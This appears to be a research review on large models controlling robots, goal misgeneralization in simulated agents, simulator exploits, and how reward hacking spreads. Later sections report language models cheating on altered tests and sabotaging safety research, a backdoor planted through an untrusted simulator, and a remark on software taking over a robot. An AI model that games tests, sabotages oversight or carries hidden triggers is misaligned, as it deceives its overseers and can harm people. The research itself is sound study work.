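At the start of each turn in Zhang and colleagues' test, the model receives three camera pictures, one from above and one from each wrist. It also receives the joint angles and the position, angle and opening of each gripper (seven numbers per arm). It gets no distances or object coordinates, so it has to judge from the pictures how far away a cup is.

The model replies with a target for one or both grippers, such as a point ten centimetres lower with the jaws open, and a short explanation. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, plans a path for the joints and runs it at 25 steps a second. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message. On the next turn, the model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target. An episode lasts at most 100 turns.

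Astra's weights never change, so it can only correct itself using the record of earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tampering with eight pick-up tasks that Astra could already do. It still succeeded in all eight with the pictures upside down, in six with them mirrored, in four with the directions of movement reversed, and in three when every movement landed about ten centimetres off. In one of the reversed episodes, it wrote a note that it had forward and back the wrong way round. OpenAI's robot hand adapted inside its network, whereas Astra does part of its adapting in written English. However, eight episodes per condition are too few to tell whether Astra adjusted or just kept trying.

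### Good at instructions, poor at contact

Astra's average hides a very uneven record. The table compares its success rates in simulation with those of DM0.5, in per cent.

| Group of RoboDojo tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |

Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number 60 per cent of the time, while no trained policy reached 5 per cent. In a tower-building task, the best trained policy succeeded 79 per cent of the time and Astra 2 per cent. In one episode, Astra knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, it picked out the right tile to match its opponent's but never completed the task in 50 trials. It also missed objects on a moving conveyor belt.

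Other general-purpose models also follow instructions better than they manipulate objects. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon through the same harness on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. The four scored between 85.89 and 99.35 out of 100 on following instructions. On general manipulation they scored between 38.79 and 46.70, while the trained policies listed beside them scored between 63 and 66. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to grip particular objects, such as a pot. The problem is partly missing knowledge, since explicit advice about gripping helped Astra with the pot.

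In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the intellectual difficulty by using simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require the gripper to turn and move at the same time, or to line up exactly with something. Astra's success rate was 11.1 per cent.

A general model's understanding of a task can be combined with a trained policy's skill at movement. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposed each stretch of movement, which Astra could accept or replace. On ten simulated RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 trials and the pair in 24, with about 86 per cent of the pair's movement coming from π0.5. But on RoboLab, where a single simulated arm mostly picks things up and puts them down, Astra alone succeeded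 in 49 of 50 trials, the pair in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. The pairing helped only on RoboDojo, probably because π0.5 had trained on those tasks and not on RoboLab's.

Pairing Astra with π0.5 helped most with robot hands. On ten simulated tasks with multi-fingered hands, scored with credit for partial progress, Astra alone averaged 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 alone averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. Astra tended to close all the fingers at once and push the object away.

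### The same weights, from 22 to 82 per cent

Some of the clumsiness comes from the software around the model. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected this in *JustRUA* when a few ordinary repairs to the RoboDojo harness improved Astra's results. The original harness kept only the two latest sets of pictures, and it finished each planned movement before showing the model anything. The planner occasionally produced a wild path, and the arm swept across the table unchecked.

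The team kept the whole history and stopped every movement after 0.8 seconds. These changes raised the overall benchmark score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 38.0, and the precision score from 12.7 to 25.0, about level with DM0.5. The team then added depth estimates computed from the ordinary pictures and let the model run code to work out where things were. The overall score reached 50.3, with all tests run in simulation.

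The precision figure may be unreliable. It comes from 111 episodes spread over all 42 tasks, and when the team set the model to reason harder, precision fell from 25.0 to 17.2, which looks more like noise than an effect of the extra reasoning. The overall gain is much larger than the noise, but an episode in the final version cost at least $12.53.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence? (2026)* reports that Astra reached a success rate of 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo. Before the test, Astra studied the benchmark's recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. During the test, it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With the same package and the usual number of steps, its success rate was roughly a third as high. The extra steps helped because Astra often noticed a failed grasp and tried again.

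The same weights can succeed on about a fifth of a benchmark or four-fifths of it, depending on the harness around them and how much time they get. This makes it hard to say what such a model can do with a body. A low score may only show that nobody has written a good harness yet, which matters to anyone who relies on low scores as evidence of safety. The high score is a poor guide to physical robots because a simulated arm can bump into the table two hundred times without wearing out, and a simulated cup can roll away without breaking.

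### On physical arms

Zhang and colleagues stopped a test of Astra on physical robot arms because the model repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. Zhou and colleagues completed their hardware trials, and Astra succeeded in 40 per cent of them. It was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed every attempt at some tasks with tighter constraints.

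Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) made the broadest hardware comparison in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They gave nine models the same pair of physical arms and six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. They ran several models at more than one setting, with 20 trials per task at each setting. A model could make at most 40 moves in a trial. Two software guards kept the arms within their limits and capped the distance of any single move.

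The score counts partial progress, so putting three objects in the safe but leaving the door open earns 75 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 48.4 per cent, slightly above Opus 5.5. Full completion was uncommon on most tasks. Models that fell short could usually identify the next step but ran out of moves, or they did something they could not undo, such as squeezing the curved cap of the pen so that it shot out of reach.

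Grasping separated the better models from the weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64 per cent of its grasps, compared with 32 to 39 per cent for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A successful grasp was harder to detect with the bowls, whose walls were so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held one or not. The only way to check was to lift. The five stronger models did this consistently and finished the stack in at least 70 per cent of trials. Weaker models misread the gripper and let go of bowls they were already holding.

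Four of those five stronger models also took part in Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, where all four scored zero on stacking bowls because they kept failing to grip the rims. The bowls, harnesses and limits on movement differed, so neither result refutes the other. But anyone predicting the outcome on the physical arms from the simulation alone would have been too pessimistic this time.

Leet and colleagues also measured the pace of improvement. They took each model that set a record when it came out, between July and October 2026, and fitted a curve of the form

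score = constant · 2^(days / D)

The estimated doubling time D is 53.9 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 36.1 to 59.5. The interval is wide mainly because Argon beat Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points, so it is uncertain whether Argon set a record. The trend covers four months and cannot continue for long, since doubling 48.4 once gives almost 97 and the scale stops at 100. GPT-6 Astra graded the video of every trial, including its own, but the drop in failed grasps and the rise in finished stacks are hard to explain by arbitrary grading.

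The models complete more tasks when they have more time. Leet and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues let Astra write programs as well as choose targets on the same type of arm, for tasks that included folding a towel and throwing at a target. Astra succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but a trial could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Delay

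The Galbot Team's walking test is the extreme case. Astra specified the poses that a simulated robot should pass through, and a pretrained controller tried to follow them. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. Each call produced about an eighth of a second of movement, and the calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, whereas a physical robot that was falling would keep falling. Even with these pauses, none of five attempts on an obstacle course reached the goal.

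Directly controlling the legs of a robot that has to balance would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested made only 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning. The researchers paused their simulator while the models decided, to measure what they could do if speed were no obstacle. The scores therefore don't show how well the models would control a robot in real time.

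A fixed arm over a table of motionless objects comes close to such a world, which is largely why the hardware results are so good. Even there, Argon sometimes took so long between moves that the arm overheated from holding itself outstretched against gravity, which ended the trial. And if someone reaches across the table while the model is processing, its next command is based on an image taken before the hand was there. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a prototype test in which the simulated world keeps moving during each model call, and the model's observations were out of date by the time it acted.

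General-purpose models are getting faster at controlling robots, but the fastest one tested is also expensive. In Leet and colleagues' trials, the best rate rose from 12.4 completed task stages per hour, for a model released in July, to 54.4, for a version of Astra released in September. That version cost $4.51 per stage, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 38 cents but took about four minutes.

Slowness gives some protection against accidents, because people have time to notice what an arm is doing and switch it off. It protects much less against deliberate misuse. Leet and colleagues track these abilities partly because they could help malicious users produce dangerous chemical or biological agents, and moving bottles around a bench can be done slowly, over a whole night if necessary. The delay also doesn't apply to a robot whose fast movements come from another network. In the Galbot Team's simulated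 tests with pretrained whole-body controllers, Astra beat published results from specialised training on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

### Programming the robot instead of steering it

A general-purpose model that is too slow to control a robot's legs directly can write a program to do it. In Berman and colleagues' tests, several models wrote Python controllers that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the intended length of the trial. The models could also train a small policy by reinforcement learning, choosing the reward and the simulated conditions themselves. Given four hours and one graphics processor, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent walking policies. In this approach, the general-purpose model does the job of the engineers who train policies in simulators, and the robot runs a small network trained only for that task. None of the models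 got a simulated humanoid up off the floor.

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tried the programming approach with a real robot dog. Eight employees, none of them roboticists, were split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to get the robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handset, then with their own software, and finally with nobody steering. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half the time. Most of its advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and laser scanner, a step on which much of the advice online is wrong. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball and push it around but could not bring it back.

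There was also an accident that day, caused by a human miscalculation rather than a learned goal. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but overlooked that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off.

In a follow-up experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the robot without a human team. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model completed four tasks in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three runs. The same tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. The version of Claude from the year before could not do the tasks alone. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no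 concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It walked the robot around behind the ball and knocked it roughly homewards, without the small corrections that a person using the handset learns in a few tries. An experienced roboticist programmed the fetch successfully, so the hardware was capable of it. The tasks the model completed so quickly were mostly software tasks, and the manufacturer had already solved the robot's walking. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about movement, but much better evidence that unfamiliar hardware is no longer a serious obstacle. Software trying to take over a robot would probably need a less skilled accomplice than some writers assume.

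### Skills that transfer as text

Ren and colleagues' system transferred written lessons, rather than new model weights, from a simulator to a robot arm. *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version and measures what each part adds.

Three copies of a model share the work of learning. The first writes programs for the simulated robot, using only the camera pictures and commands that a real robot would also have. The second has access to the simulator's internal data, including exactly where everything went, and explains why an attempt failed. Its advice must refer to things the first copy can observe and can't include the simulator's private numbers. The third keeps a proposed lesson only if further trials show that it helps. This resembles teacher-student training, except that the lessons are sentences and snippets of code.

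The system first collects small skills, such as how to grip a certain kind of object, and then freezes them and learns plans that combine them. On the robot, the model draws its next program from

P( program | goal, observations so far, list of commands, small skills, plans )

Practice changes only the last two items. The weights, which determine P, are the same before and after.

GPT-6 Astra attempted four tasks with a real UR5e robot arm, 20 times each, with no prior practice on the arm. Success rates are percentages.

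| Real task | No learned skills | Small skills only | Small skills and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| Sort objects by colour or kind | 35 | 80 | 85 |
| Arrange cubes into an equation | 35 | 65 | 85 |
| Open a drawer, fill it, close it | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 27.5 | 56.25 | 78.75 |

This is unusually clean evidence of transfer, because the experimenter can remove the notes without retraining the model. With the notes, successes rose from 22 to 63 out of 80, an increase far too large to be luck. Astra was using notes written by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulator's private information also mattered. In a simulated test on unfamiliar tasks, Astra succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the full set of notes, 39 per cent with notes learned without the second copy's diagnosis, and 2 per cent with none.

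Related systems support the result, with qualifications. *ASPIRE* (2026) moved written skills from a simulator to a real robot with a different body, and success at lifting a drink can rose from 65 to 95 per cent. The written skills shortened the learning, but the model still had to debug its programs on the real robot. *RoboBridge* (2026) found that skills from simulation helped immediately on three real tasks, and more after ten episodes of practice on the hardware.

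Notes do not always help. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration of the task in a different layout, its success in simulation fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent, and describing the same movements in words lowered it to 12.9. Wang and colleagues let the model build its own library of skills and also saw no clear benefit. A likely reason is that an example includes details that are wrong for the new scene, such as where the cup stood. The third copy used by He and colleagues is meant to discard such lessons, and without it success on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 56 to 43 per cent.

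An inspector can also read written skills before anyone switches the robot on. An instruction to keep pushing when something blocks the drawer, for example, would appear in plain words. Nobody can read a policy's weights that way. But the notes contain only what the model learned in practice. What it learned in its original training is still in its weights and determines how it applies the notes.

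As with a copied policy, the simulator and the robot must accept the same commands, so programs written for most video games won't run on a robot. A model could still write down what it learned in a game about searching a room or planning an errand, but none of these studies tested notes from a commercial game on a robot.

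## Do goals learned in a simulated world persist when the world changes?

Goals learned in small simulated worlds often persist when the world changes, including goals nobody meant to teach. The evidence comes mostly from mazes and arcade games, where researchers train an agent, change one thing about the world and watch where the agent goes. This evidence is relevant to the third of the five premises, that a goal persists when the surroundings change, but little of it involves robots.

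*Goal Misgeneralization* defines its title term as competently pursuing a wrong aim while remaining able to do the intended task well with a little extra training or prompting. An agent without that remaining ability has lost a skill, which the paper's definition excludes.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference between losing competence and competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had trained beside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around every obstacle and kept losing points. The agent could observe its points, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

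A badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that looks as if the agent learned the wrong goal. To distinguish the two, one can work out how much reward the behaviour would receive in the changed world under the original reward. If it would receive a lot, the designers rewarded the wrong thing, as with the racing drone that squeezed its rival into a gate. If it would receive little, the reward was right but the agent learned a different goal, as with the agent that ran past the coin.

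Langosco and colleagues also tested their statistical definition, which compares how well an agent with a goal and a device without one explain an observed path. They generated paths on a 20-by-20 grid to imitate different kinds of failure. For paths that led reliably to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. For paths that followed a memorised route and wandered at random off it, the probability was 0.07. The calculation needs a list of every goal the agent might have. Such a list is easy to write for a grid, but there is no practical way to write one for a physical setting such as a house.

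### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin experiment used 100,000 different training levels, which varied widely in everything except the position of the coin. It was unclear whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or just to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

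An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it now and then, so the number of missed coins is hard to interpret on its own. The team worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The real agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent far more likely to collect it.

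In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then trained it with the cheese at varying spots around the corner, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until those spots covered quite a large region.

The team trained another mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. It's debatable whether this was a mistake, because the training hadn't established whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

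The keys-and-chests game is closer to how engineers reward robots. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having, and it learned to value them for their own sake. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the screen displayed in a corner.

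An agent can pursue the wrong goal when only the length of an episode changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One version trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it gathered fewer apples than a version trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed the problem. Robots often train in episodes of seconds or minutes and then work for hours, so designers could easily overlook this change.

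Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in goal when it's easier to learn than the real one, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often during training. Their rates don't measure how common wrong goals are in ordinary training, since the researchers built most of these worlds so that two goals would coincide. The experiments do show that agents trained with a correct reward can learn a wrong goal.

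### How often must training separate two goals?

If 2 per cent of levels was enough for the coin, perhaps a little variety is all anyone needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined this both on paper and in mazes. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the stand-in goal could do badly by the true one. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and a share β of the levels that the agent meets afterwards. Scores run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal costs more than C in a distinguishing level. An agent that pursues the stand-in perfectly can then lose

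at most α in training, but more than β·C afterwards

Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible average score, and α is no bigger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal scores well enough to pass. With α at 1 per cent, β at 100 per cent and C at 0.8, an agent that loses at most 0.01 in training would lose more than 0.8 in use. The theorem proves only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

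The proposed remedy changes what training aims for. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best score anyone could get there minus the score the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises the average score, whereas *minimax regret* training looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

max over levels [ best possible score − score of π ]

To do this, a second program, the adversary, keeps searching for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can pick mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The subtraction matters because an adversary that looked only for low scores could choose mazes where walls seal off the cheese. No agent can score in those mazes, so the regret is zero and an adversary searching for high regret does not select them. In theory, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of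 the best possible in any mix of levels it meets later, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels and the agent can observe everything relevant about them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three mazes. The cheese was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Domain randomisation, the standard method for robots, produced mice with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and keys mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese when the share was 1 per cent.

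The most capable adversary could edit levels as well as store them, and in one set of runs a route-finding program supplied the best possible score. This combination was robust in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Most real tasks have no such program, so the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's best score so far. In keys and chests this estimate was poor because the agent rarely happened to do well on the unusual levels, and the same adversary then did worse than plain domain randomisation.

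These thresholds depend on the experiment's setup, in which the team gave the mouse the dish's position six times in its input to bias it towards the wrong goal. Randomisation cannot separate two goals that always coincide, as noted earlier, and these results show that it can also fail when the goals differ only rarely. A simulator with thousands of variants may contain only a few dozen that would reveal the wrong goal, and these will barely affect the average reward.

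Regret-based training also needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is still correct in them. When training contained no such levels, the method could work only if the adversary's edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese in a simulator where its position can be changed.

### Goals left over from earlier training

A network trained on games and then retrained for a robot may keep some of what it learned from the games. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained to reach a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and counted which object it reached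 first.

When faced with objects they had never seen, the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though nothing in the reward favoured one unfamiliar object over another. They did not just look for whatever they had trained on last. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would choose. Leaving aside near-ties, the predictions were right for about 90 per cent of the pairs that the researchers had not used to fit the scores.

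Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result for the mouse with the yellow gem, but the preference also depended on the objects. An agent trained on red crosses mainly looked for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly looked for red things. These results don't give a general rule for which feature a network will follow.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one.

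Brown and Young explain this with a model that has only ten changing numbers, against 4.8 million in the networks. In its simplest form, the value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the value of the target object to a fixed level and then stops, dividing the increase between colour and shape. If the level is 1 and everything starts at 0, the arithmetic goes like this:

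| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it's red, which leaves only 0.5 to share out. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, even though it trained on crosses last. The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the preferred object for 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs. A version that used only the last stage was right for 77 per cent, and one that left out the order of the stages was right for 87 per cent. An agent's training history therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages matters mostly in particular cases, such as when the two targets share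 a feature.

Brown and Young's experiment is the best available evidence on whether a goal could survive retraining. It suggests that the answer may depend on what the game and the robot task have in common. If both reward approaching a human figure, for example, retraining might reinforce the old preference rather than replace it. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network in one kind of maze. They also used reinforcement learning in both stages, whereas the robots with game-trained networks described earlier mostly learned by imitation.

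### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Vision-language-action models behave similarly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that had learned to pick up household objects in simulation. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models almost always went to where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

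The team then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three models still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. So the instruction did affect these three, but by directing them to a location memorized in training.

π0.5 had not lost track of the object. When the instruction named a wine bottle, the part of the network that processed those words responded to the bottle's new position. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can influence the movement. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. With the route through the image blocked, it never did. With the direct route from instruction to movement blocked, it did so 64 times. The network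 was using what it saw, and a remembered place was overriding it.

In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked, so no test in familiar surroundings would have revealed the conflict. Strengthening one route and suppressing the other while the model ran, without further training, raised task success with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

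A model that reaches for an object's old location may not have that location as a goal. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and a model told to pick it up still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. That looks more like a memorised movement than a goal. Putting an obstacle in the arm's way would help distinguish the two, by showing whether the arm finds another path to the empty spot.

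Physical arms make related errors. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a trial in which a robot picked up a can of Coke when told to pick up something else. Similarly, the table-clearing robots, which were trained on real demonstrations, kept sorting in their usual way.

### Rewards earned from a simulator's mistakes

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Simulators make this more likely because a learning algorithm will try millions of actions, including ones no engineer thought to check.

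The best-known example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents trained in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward while they were all out of sight, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Through self-play, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. These strategies are sensible, but seekers also learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the room to the shelter, and some hiders exploited faulty contact physics to force the ramps out of the play area.

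Riding the box worked because the simulator moved an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not the agent was touching the floor. A real wheel has to push against the surface under it. If a robot stands on a box, holds on to it and turns its wheels, it pushes the box backwards as hard as it pushes itself forwards, so the robot and box stay where they are.

Evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best designs in a population, find such faults too. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Several concern virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Some of his swimmers moved at absurd speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in short steps, assuming that speed and force stayed constant within each one. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring,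 that method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (h·ω)²

where h is the length of a step and ω is 2π times the number of swings a second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent more energy every second, which nobody would notice. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. Evolution had found free fuel. Most modern engines calculate motion in ways that avoid this particular error.

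If engineers copied such a swimmer's controller to a physical machine, the machine would twitch without going fast, because real water supplies no free energy. Any copied policy has fixed weights, so it will keep using an exploit that no longer works. The navigation policies that learned to cut through solid space in a faulty simulator would drive a robot into the furniture, which may damage the robot or something else.

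Some shortcuts don't depend on a fault in the simulator. When Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their speed over the ground, some evolved into tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over. A real tower could do the same. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing little dirt could learn to point its camera at the ceiling, which would work as well in a kitchen as in a simulator. Such shortcuts should transfer at least as easily as any other skill.

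A general tendency to exploit loopholes transfers to the robot only if the reward and a way of searching transfer with the policy. A small copied policy contains particular tricks and can't look for new ones. A robot that kept learning in the kitchen with the same poor reward could find new loopholes, because training would favour whatever ones the kitchen offered. So could a system that plans ahead and scores its plans with a learned model of that reward.

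### A delivery robot and the far wall

Suppose engineers train a hospital robot in simulation to carry supplies to a table. The simulator varies the beds, the lighting, the grip of the floor and the shape of the ward, but it always puts the table against the wall opposite the door. The robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the table. Since driving to the far wall earns the same reward during training, the robot could learn a policy that heads for the wall. If the table in the real ward stood beside the door, that robot would still drive to the far wall.

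If the skill and the learned goal both transfer, the robot steers round the beds, passes the table and parks at the far wall. If a trolley blocks one aisle, it takes the other, which is a sign that it has a goal. A supervisor watching would see nothing wrong until the end of the drive. The harm is probably a late delivery, though it could be worse if the supplies were urgent or someone was lying by that wall. The errand gives the robot no use for more power or resources. Because the robot gets no reward on the ward, it will keep making the same mistake.

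The skill might transfer without the goal. For example, the far wall of the real ward might be glass, which the depth camera doesn't register as a wall. The robot could still drive and avoid beds, but it would circle or stop because it saw nothing it had learned to head for. Engineers who only wanted the driving skill might be happy with this. They could then train the robot to reach a new destination, as the team with the Doom-trained robot did when it added a new reward for reaching the pillar.

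If neither the skill nor the goal transfers, the wheels respond later than they did in the simulator, and the robot swerves and hits the door frame. The crash doesn't show where the robot was heading. Engineers will reasonably improve the motor model, and the robot may then drive smoothly to the wrong wall. Better transfer of skill can reveal a wrong goal that poor driving had hidden. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more generally that training methods that make an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal can make the outcome worse.

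A simple fix is to move the table in the simulator, but it has to move often enough. If it stood elsewhere in only one of every hundred simulated wards, a policy that always went to the wall would lose at most 1 per cent of its reward. In two of the three mazes, 1 per cent was too little to correct the goal under domain randomisation.

### The experiment that is missing

We have found no study in which researchers put a policy with a known wrong goal on a physical robot. One may exist, since the robotics literature is large and researchers might have described the experiment in other terms.

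The closest study comes from security research. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dishonest simulator maker could plant a behaviour in other people's robots. Their altered simulator taught a policy to do its proper task and also to perform one fixed action whenever a certain object came into view. They copied the resulting policies to two physical robots, one crossing an intersection and one carrying a ball to a table. In the recorded examples, both robots did their jobs normally until the object appeared, then performed the planted action and crashed.

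The hardware evidence is a few videos and a plot of two runs, so little can be concluded about reliability. It does show that an unwanted response learned in a simulator can persist on hardware and go unnoticed in ordinary tests. But the response was an action, such as speeding up, whereas a goal would have led the robot to take different actions depending on the obstacles it met.

The delivery robot would make a reasonable test of that, using a small wheeled robot in an ordinary room. An experimenter would train two policies in the same simulator with the same reward, one with the table always by the far wall and the other with the table placed anywhere. Moving the table in the simulator would confirm that the first policy goes to the wall and the second to the table. Both policies would then run on the robot, sometimes with the table by the wall, to check that the robot can still drive,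 and sometimes with it elsewhere. In some trials a box should block the direct route, because a robot that goes around it is steering, while one that pushes against it is probably repeating a movement. Starting from a different door would help show whether the first policy learned to go to the wall opposite the door or just straight ahead.

The test can be small. If the first policy went to the wall in 90 per cent of simulated trials, 30 trials on the robot would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent. A follow-up could retrain the first policy on real drives to tables in other places and count how many drives it takes before the robot stops preferring the wall. That would measure how strongly a goal learned in a simulator resists retraining, which nobody can yet do for any robot.

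## Do unwanted tendencies of language models appear when they control robots?

A general-purpose model may bring bad habits to a robot. A bad habit learned in a training task matters in a warehouse only if it spreads beyond that task and still appears when the model takes input from a camera and controls motors. Researchers have studied the spread in some detail, but only on computers. Evidence that such a habit reaches a robot comes mainly from one small experiment with a robot dog.

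### Cheating that spreads

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, which the training had never rewarded. In the same year Taylor and colleagues reported in *School of Reward Hacks* that models trained to imitate demonstrations of cheating also developed other unwanted behavior.

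In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning experiment at Redwood Research with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail. The model could earn reward only by cheating, for example by returning the exact answers needed to pass the tests. Its prompt hinted at how to cheat. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time.

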